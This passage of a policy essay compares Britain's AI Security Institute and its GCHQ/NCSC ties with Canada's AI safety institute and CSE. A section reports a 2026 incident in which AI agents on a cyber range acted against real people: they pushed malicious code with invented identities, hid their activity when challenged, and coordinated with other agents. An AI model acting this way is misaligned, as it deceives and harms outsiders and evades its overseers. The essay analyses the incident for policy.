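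The NCSC was well placed to lead because departments already rely on it for security advice and had reason to trust it with their code. The agency's divided interests also matter less here. GCHQ might want to keep a flaw in a foreign ministry's router secret, but it has little reason to leave a flaw in software that only a British department uses. The pilots therefore make a good case for having the NCSC help defend the government with AI, but a much weaker one for involving it in deciding which dangers AISI studies, because scanning code for flaws requires no such decision.

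### When AISI's agents acted against real people

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. The traffic came from an AI agent that AISI was testing on a cyber range. The agent was supposed to attack only the simulated network, but it had been trying to deceive real people on the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an experiment that compared a new range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

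In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. When challenged in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of harm but admitted that in several cases people's vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

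AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary with models their developers had trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not finish the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the task was possible, so the mistake is only part of the explanation. AISI was not sure whether or when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

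AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily, and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. By then it had tightened limits on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. Several AISI teams had done this work with support from the NCSC. The models had no internet access when AISI ran Zero Energy.

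Defenders can fairly claim that the incident shows why AISI needs security expertise. Its own security staff caught the problem, and the NCSC then helped fix the weaknesses that had allowed it. A laboratory that tests dangerous AI agents has to contain them, as a virology laboratory contains viruses, and the NCSC has long experience of limiting what an intruder can do inside a network. Without such help, an institute might have taken longer than two months to restart its tests, or restarted them less safely.

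But AISI had worked with the NCSC for years before July, and the partnership did not prevent the incident. AISI wrote that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered the decision quickly enough. That was an ordinary management failure, which secret intelligence would not have corrected. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm, but nobody was watching the experiment itself.

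*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. AISI, a government institute with intelligence ties, made mistakes similar to those of private companies, so the ties do not seem to have made it much more or less careful than they were.

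The incident is also awkward for both sides because AISI set out to measure misuse and found models deceiving people without being asked to. Critics who want more attention to alignment can point out that the clearest real example of an alignment problem came as a surprise, in a test meant for something else. But an institute with no interest in hacking would not have run the test, and might not have seen the behaviour until later. AISI said it would analyse the incident as both a cyber security and an alignment issue. It also planned an independent review by METR, a civilian American nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

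### Trust and access to unreleased models

Defenders argue that clearances and secure systems earn AISI the trust of developers, who can refuse to give it access to a model. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos Preview while keeping it from the public, and AISI describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off a developer's filters. A company would be reckless to allow this if the institute could not keep the model safe.

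In September, however, the White House also had a say in the companies' decision. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office for cyber security. A senior American official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and also justified the request "because they're American companies".

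Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, a British government institute, and limited it to a group of American organisations. Nationality mattered more for access than AISI's cleared staff, long record of testing or partnership with GCHQ.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report of the request and the Telegraph's report on 11 October that Washington had reversed it. The actual interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic was already withholding its model when the story broke. On 12 October Britain's Cabinet Office announced that AISI was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". AISI then tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November, which shows that access had been restored.

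GCHQ may have helped. It has shared intelligence with the American National Security Agency for decades, and British cyber officials would have been well placed to address the White House's stated worry about the security of computer systems. But nobody has published evidence that they did, and the government's word "work" could also refer to efforts by diplomats, ministers and AISI's own staff, as well as intelligence officers.

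Several other explanations are plausible. Donald Trump and Andy Burnham met at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the dispute became public, and could have discussed it then or later. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presents the reversal as part of a softer American attitude to international AI safety work, and notes that Trump's new task force had told developers two days earlier to report security incidents. The American government may also have finished its own tests. AISI also had a civilian route to Washington. In July it had studied a Chinese model's hacking ability with its American counterpart (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

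The dispute refutes a claim that defenders sometimes make, that intelligence ties guarantee access. It does not refute the weaker premise about trust, because the White House did not complain that AISI was insecure, and a less secure institute might have lost access for longer. If the British government wants a guarantee, it needs an agreement with Washington or a law that binds companies operating in Britain, and neither depends on GCHQ having a role inside AISI.

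AISI has also run open models on its cyber ranges, which it can do without anyone's permission. An institute that lost access to every closed model could still follow the open ones, though it would be some months behind.

### What civilian evaluators can do

The claim that no civilian body could do as well is the hardest of the four premises to defend, because private organisations already run comparable tests. Irregular, for example, also tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of challenges in which models must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and includes a table comparing the model's success rates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

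| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular and AISI used different methods, but both found that GPT-6 Astra was far better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's results are arguably more useful for tracking future progress. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, so AISI can now tell them apart on that range only by cost and speed. Models can still improve on Irregular's harder challenges, and its targets are real products.

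METR is best known for timing skilled people on software tasks, then using those times to measure how long a task an AI agent can complete. This work requires careful experiments but no secret information. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles the public evidence on Mythos rather than reporting new tests, and addresses the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several measures of hacking ability. Such checks are valuable when a company has a commercial reason to make its model sound powerful, but they depend on other people publishing their results.

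Even inside AISI, the skills seem largely civilian. According to The New York Times, the leader of its red team, which attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American computer scientist who joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

AISI's main advantage may be money. The New York Times reports that its government backing totals £360 million, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI can also pay specialists up to £145,000 a year, which is low by the standards of AI companies but high for a civil servant. A well-funded civilian institute could hire the same people, but it could not see GCHQ's intelligence on particular attackers and would have more trouble turning a result into same-day advice for hospitals and power companies. These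 losses matter, but they would affect a fairly small part of AISI's work. Most of its work on safeguards, persuasion and alignment would go on much as before.

Private evaluators have their own weakness because they often depend on AI companies for income as well as access. Irregular, for example, sells its services to the developers whose models it tests. A public institute does not need developers' money for its ordinary work, which is a good reason for the government to run one, but not a reason to involve an intelligence agency.

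### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, criticises the use of frontier AI in defence, a more basic objection than who has clearance. Responding to AISI's new name and its partnership with Dstl, Khlaaf (2025) did not mention GCHQ but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security might lead governments to approve AI systems for defence before they were ready. She argued that such systems could endanger national security, because adversaries can exploit their flaws and extract sensitive training data. She called for independent evaluation of the kind engineers use for safety-critical systems, "insulated from industry partnerships".

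Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, explain what established safety engineering would require, starting with the work of Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who developed early methods of analysing nuclear risk. Starr separated the scientific question of how likely an accident is from the public question of how much risk people will accept. He thought that in a democracy, the technical expert's job was only to measure the risk, and society decided how much was tolerable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life, so that engineers could check a design against it.

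Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI has no such agreed limits, and that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own instead. They call this "safety revisionism" because it keeps the terms of safety engineering but weakens their meanings. They write mainly about military AI in the United States, where they think talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse for lower standards.

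Zero Energy shows how the problem can arise in Britain. AISI established that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened network, and Thesis9 reports that AISI thought this supported OpenAI's decision to rate the model "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level on the company's own scale. OpenAI then released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people seeking fuller access. That may have been reasonable, but OpenAI wrote the scale, chose the safeguards and decided they were enough. AISI supplied a measurement, and no minister or parliament had said what level of risk the public would accept.

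A safety engineer would also start from a particular use. The same model creates different hazards when it helps a hospital check its own network than when it answers questions from anonymous strangers. A general test of ability cannot establish that either use is safe. AISI partly avoids this objection because it does not declare any system safe, and its autonomous systems team borrows methods from the nuclear industry. The greater danger is that a company or a minister will treat a successful round of AISI tests as approval.

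Khlaaf's demand for independence from industry is a serious problem for AISI, which relies on companies for access and has recruited some of its senior staff from them. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. GCHQ could in principle make AISI more independent, because GCHQ's experts do not need an AI company to tell them how attackers behave. But an agency that hopes to use AI for intelligence also has an interest in the test results. If AISI ever tested a model that GCHQ wanted to buy, the evaluators should not answer to GCHQ or the company selling it.

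More clearances would not answer this objection. A cleared team can run a very realistic attack and still have no agreed standard for judging the result. Setting a standard would require public debate about acceptable risk, which secrecy makes harder.

### Advice without a say in priorities

AISI can consult the NCSC as a hospital consults the fire service about a new building, taking its advice on safety without letting it decide which wards to build. Needing the NCSC's knowledge for a cyber range is no reason to give it a vote on whether AISI should study cyber attacks, deceptive models or biased ones.

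The NCSC's documented contributions in 2026 were almost all advice or practical help. It was consulted on the harder ranges, supported the security work after the July incident and published guidance alongside the Zero Energy results. It came closest to having a say in decisions during the pause, when it supported work that included improving how AISI makes decisions about the risks of its tests. An agency that helps to decide which experiments are too dangerous could end up deciding which ones happen. There is no sign that the NCSC used the review in this way, and AISI needed a strict review after an accident involving real people.

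Advice can also change priorities without anyone intending it. Suppose AISI has six engineers free for six months. They could build a cyber range with a live security team defending it, or study whether AI agents hide their mistakes from supervisors. Each project needs all six. The NCSC then offers to lend three experts for the range, which would free three of AISI's engineers for other work. The range now seems the better choice, so AISI postpones the study for another year, though the NCSC never asked it to.

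AISI could guard against this by choosing its main projects before asking the agencies what they can contribute, and by reserving some money for outside help on subjects that interest no agency. In the example, hiring three experts for six months would be enough to put the two projects back on equal terms.

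## Canada's institute and the Communications Security Establishment

Canada allows a rough test of whether ties to intelligence agencies narrow what a public AI institute studies. Like Britain, it has a government AI institute and a signals agency, CSE, but the public record shows much less contact between the two than between AISI and GCHQ. If such ties do narrow research, Canada's institute should study a wider range of subjects than AISI.

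### A small office and two research programmes

The Canadian government launched its institute on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute, an office in the federal innovation department, handles policy and international work itself. For research, it relies on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit that funds academics, and the National Research Council (NRC), a government body with its own laboratories.

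CIFAR received C$27 million, more than half the total. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, reports that a research council would guide CIFAR's programme, with members from CIFAR, the NRC and Canada's three national AI institutes, plus three people recruited through an open call. Brooks mentions no intelligence agency on the council, whereas GCHQ's director had a seat on the equivalent British board. Security was still part of the Canadian plan from the start, because the NRC, a civilian body, was to run a programme that followed government priorities "like cybersecurity and national security".

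The plan was also broad. CIFAR initially used the international survey of AI risks led by Yoshua Bengio to guide its priorities. Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, said researchers needed to work urgently on bias and AI-generated disinformation but that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*). The government had not yet decided which risks it would test models for, or whether it would try to test them before release.

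In French, the institute has had "security" in its name since it opened, because *sécurité* covers both safety and security. In the English launch announcement, the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, praises the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", probably because someone translated his words from French. Within a year the institute was funding research on bias, the subject AISI had just given up, which is another reason not to infer too much from AISI's new name.

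### What CSE wants from the institute

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) has said it would like to work with the institute, but there is no public evidence that it has a formal role there. In its AI strategy, CSE aimed to widen its contact with research bodies, such as the NRC, the Canadian institute and others that are learning to test the safety of AI models. It also hoped for partnerships with "AI Safety Institutes" in general. These intentions do not establish that CSE advises the institute, pays for its research or sees its results.

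Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the department's minister, describes the institute's partners at some length. It names CIFAR, the NRC, the national AI institutes, foreign institutes and the Canadian AI company Cohere, but not CSE. This is fairly good evidence against a large, acknowledged partnership, though officials would probably leave informal advice out of such a briefing. Belonging to the same government is weak evidence of a link between CSE and the institute, since the coast guard and the tax agency belong to it too.

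CSE could offer supercomputers, a secure place to handle secrets and long experience using machine learning to translate foreign messages and detect malicious software. It would also bring the same conflict of interest as GCHQ. Its strategy includes helping others build secure AI, but also researching "AI system vulnerabilities and exploitation" and using AI in foreign cyber operations.

The strategy also shows more about a signals agency's preferences than anything GCHQ has published about AISI. CSE expects some of the greatest threats to come from misuse, including disinformation, fraud and malware that acts on its own. But it also defines AI safety as making systems work as their developers intended, without unintended harm, and says its mission needs both safety and security. CSE therefore has no obvious reason to oppose alignment research.

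CSE is more directly involved in public research through universities. It and the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, a federal funding body, jointly offer grants to what they call research communities. Critics worried about a signals agency shaping academic work would do better to examine who chooses the grants' subjects than to look for CSE's influence at the institute.

CSE has also published some of its own research, including UMAP, a method of turning complicated data into a simple picture in which similar items appear close together. CSE first used it on malicious software and released the code in 2018. By CSE's count, people have downloaded it more than 40 million times, and epidemiologists used it to study COVID-19. Signals agencies can therefore choose to publish a discovery, although GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret. But UMAP was easier to release, because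 publishing a general statistical tool does not make foreign messages harder to read.

### Criticism of CSE's own AI

The best-documented Canadian criticism of CSE over AI concerns the agency's own use of the technology. In 2024 the National Security Transparency Advisory Group, a federal advisory body, called on security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of the AI systems they used or planned to use. CSE and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service agreed that transparency was important but said their work limited what they could disclose, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

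The group's concern would be just as serious if the institute did not exist. Suppose CSE uses a model to select intercepted messages for an analyst to read. The public might reasonably want to know how often it selects innocent people's messages, but the answer would not show whether CIFAR funds enough alignment work. An objection to CSE's effect on public research would need different evidence, such as a university team that changed its subject to win a CSE grant, or a test the institute could not publish because CSE had contributed to it.

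### What the institute has funded

The table lists the main research that the Canadian institute and its partners have announced. Most of the table comes from the minister's briefing, whose latest entries date from November 2025.

| Programme | Size | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR's Catalyst grants, June 2025 | 10 projects | Misinformation, models aligned with human values, safety in real-world use |
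| Alignment partnership with AISI, July 2025 | C$1 million | Alignment |
| CIFAR's Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 projects | AI-generated material in the justice system, dialect bias |
| NRC projects, by late 2025 | 13 projects | Deepfake detection, safe robots, risks from AI agents, ways of testing models |
| CIFAR's further grants, March 2026 | Over C$1 million | Problems that involve society as well as technology |

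CIFAR also announced C$1 million for a "global AI safety initiative" in February 2026, the month AISI announced its alignment grants. This is probably the money promised to AISI in July 2025, so counting both announcements would overstate Canada's spending on alignment.

Both Solution Networks study societal harms. One studies AI-generated material in court. A fraudster might submit a fake recording as evidence, and once judges know that such fakes exist, a guilty person might dismiss a real recording as fake. The other network studies dialect bias. A model trained mostly on standard English or French may misunderstand people who speak differently, so a government chatbot could give them worse advice even though it applies the same rules to every message. Peter Kyle said AISI would not judge this kind of unfairness.

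Cyber security is much less visible. The NRC was supposed to cover it, but none of the subjects the department names for the NRC's 13 projects is plainly about hacking. The work on AI agents could cover cyber attacks, loss of control or both. Without a full list of projects and their costs, nobody can work out what share of the budget goes to each kind of risk. But the public record shows that societal harms are a substantial part of the programme and that alignment has at least some dedicated money.

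Some of the institute's other work also crosses these categories. It and Australia lead research on AI-generated content for the international network of AI institutes. It has also helped test models in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. A model that refuses in English to explain how to make a weapon might explain it in Telugu, which is a misuse problem, but it might also give Telugu speakers worse medical advice.

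In 2026 the institute began studying how a company responds to dangerous users, a question that fits none of the categories neatly. After a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February, it emerged that OpenAI had earlier banned the killer from ChatGPT without telling the police. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 10 April that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. Later that month he said the institute was still working with the company to get access to its safety protocols, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. The institute seems to have had trouble getting even documents from OpenAI, let alone models.

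### The 2026 strategy

In June 2026 the government promised the institute another C$50 million to help it track new risks, do more technical research and run "transparent evaluations" of models (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). This equals the institute's original budget but is only about 2% of the strategy's C$2.3 billion total (CFJC Today, *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close ‘adoption gap’*, 2026). The strategy is mostly about getting Canadians to use AI.

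In the strategy, the government promised to protect vulnerable groups from "algorithmic biases" and to work with AI companies against cyber and national security threats. It also planned to speed up applied AI research with the police and the "security and intelligence agencies", on subjects such as fraud and cyber defence. The research plan is probably the strategy's clearest opportunity for CSE to get involved, but the government listed it separately from the institute's funding and gave the institute no part in it.

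An agreement with more direct consequences for the institute came on 13 October, when Solomon visited London. Canada and Britain renewed their institutes' partnership and agreed to share sensitive reporting through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Canada, Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. CSE and GCHQ both belong to it, so they may well carry some of these reports, though the announcement names neither agency. The governments also planned to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The institute could therefore move closer to CSE even if nobody in Ottawa intends it.

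### Access to unreleased models

Britain got access to unreleased models through AISI, but the first Canadian body known to get access to Anthropic's Mythos was the signals agency. In mid-April 2026, when AISI had already tested Mythos Preview, no Canadian department or company could use it. *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Solomon still felt confident after meeting Anthropic's executives. He cited the abilities of both the institute and the Cyber Centre.

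Canada got access to Mythos in early June through the Cyber Centre, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. Anthropic had just expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 participants to roughly 200. The project lets selected organisations use the model to find weaknesses before attackers do. Solomon told reporters that access would help Canada "protect our institutions", Global News reported. It is unclear whether the institute can also use the model.

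Anthropic was looking for organisations that protect critical infrastructure or national security, which is the Cyber Centre's job. That may explain the centre's access better than the reason defenders of close ties could give, that companies trust signals agencies with dangerous models. Using a model to find flaws in government systems is different from testing whether its developer has made it safe. If the institute has no access of its own, Canada can use a strong model for defence but has no independent civilian check on the model itself.

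The US government can override either arrangement, because Britain and Canada both need its permission to use American models. That same month the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI shutdown and the risk to Canada’s data centres*. Anthropic could not separate its foreign customers quickly enough, so it shut off Fable 5 for everyone three days after launch. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so it had either kept or regained access. Jon Ferguson of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, which manages the country's .ca web addresses, criticised foreign dependence rather than CSE, telling BetaKit that Mythos exposed how vulnerable Canada is without AI capacity of its own.

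### Canadian secrecy law

Canada's Access to Information Act covers CSE, so anyone in Canada can send it a request. Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not cover GCHQ. Under section 15 of the Canadian Act, officials may withhold a record if releasing it could reasonably be expected to harm international affairs, national defence or efforts to stop hostile activities. They must consider that harm, and can still choose to release the record. British officials using section 23 of the British Act do not have to consider whether release would cause harm.

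Canada protects other governments' secrets more strictly than its own. Section 13 requires officials to withhold information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, unless that government agrees to its release or has published it. Suppose the Canadian institute tests whether a model can break into a hospital's network. If CSE described the attack method, officials would have to consider whether releasing the description would do harm, but if Britain's NCSC supplied the same description in confidence, they would have to withhold it unless Britain agreed to its release. The new partnership could therefore put more of the institute's work under the stricter rule.

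A requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can read the disputed record and order its release, though a government body can challenge the order in the Federal Court. As in Britain, officials can sometimes refuse to say whether a record exists. The law makes it somewhat easier to find out about CSE's work than about GCHQ's, but a requester may still learn little.

Canada also has a review body, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, with a wider remit than Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees GCHQ. The agency can examine CSE and national security work in any federal department. Once a review has begun, it has a legal right to see all relevant material they hold, including classified material but not cabinet secrets. If CSE and the institute ran the hospital test together, the agency could read both sides' papers. The British committee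 would have no clear right to see AISI's.

By January 2026 the agency had told ministers that it would study how security bodies define, use and oversee AI. Its chair, Marie Deschamps, warned that her staff might inspect some systems themselves. She wrote to CSE's chief and to Solomon, but also to bodies such as the food inspection agency, so the inquiry extends well beyond spy agencies. It covers the government's use of AI for national security, not the choice of subjects for public research, but it could uncover contact between CSE and the institute if that contact involved a security project.

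### Does the prediction hold?

| | Britain's AISI | The Canadian institute |
|---|---|---|
| Documented ties to the signals agency | Partnership with the NCSC; a GCHQ official as interim director, 2025–26 | CSE's stated wish to engage it; possible contact through the Five Eyes |
| Budget | £66 million a year | C$50 million over five years, with another C$50 million promised in 2026 |
| Who does the research | Mostly its own staff, with some grants | Mostly CIFAR's academics and the NRC |
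| Bias | Outside its focus since February 2025 | Funded, including work on dialects |
| Alignment | Its own team, and a £27 million grant programme with partners | C$1 million for that programme, and some CIFAR projects |
| Cyber attacks | A large testing programme | Within the NRC's remit, with few details public |
| Unreleased models | Tests them by agreement with companies | No confirmed access of its own to Mythos |

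The prediction holds for research on bias, which Canada's institute funds and the institute with closer ties to a signals agency has put outside its focus.

Britain's AISI has closer intelligence ties than the Canadian institute but has attracted far more money for alignment research, contrary to critics' claim that such ties push that research aside. The Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about C$50 million at C$1.85 to the pound, as much as the Canadian institute's entire original five-year budget. The comparison is less clear relative to budget, because AISI has not said how much of its own money it spends on alignment.

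Even the difference over bias may have little to do with CSE or GCHQ. CIFAR funds academics with many interests, while AISI does much of its research with its own staff. When AISI invited outsiders to propose projects on systemic safety, it also funded work on trade unions and judges. Canada's two official languages may make dialect bias a more obvious subject there. Ministers in the two countries also made different choices about bias.

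Canada's institute may do less visible work on hacking because it lacks the money. Its budget of C$10 million a year is less than a tenth of AISI's, and AISI took five months to build a single advanced cyber range. Another possible reason is that the Cyber Centre already does this work. In that case, Canada as a whole might devote as large a share of its effort to cyber security as Britain does, and the institute would look broader only because the signals agency did the narrower work.

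The causation could also run the other way, with AISI's research agenda leading to its ties to GCHQ. A government that wants its institute to test models for hacking will probably look for help from people who understand hacking, and many of them work for signals agencies. An institute that mainly studies misinformation and dialects has less need for their help.

Comparing two countries cannot separate these explanations, because any difference between them could account for the result. Comparing all ten members of the international network of AI institutes would work somewhat better if each published its budget by subject and its links to intelligence agencies. Canada may soon offer a cleaner test. If CSE gained a formal role at the institute while the minister, the budget and CIFAR's part stayed the same, and the institute then funded fewer projects on bias and misinformation, critics would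 have much better evidence than the present comparison provides.
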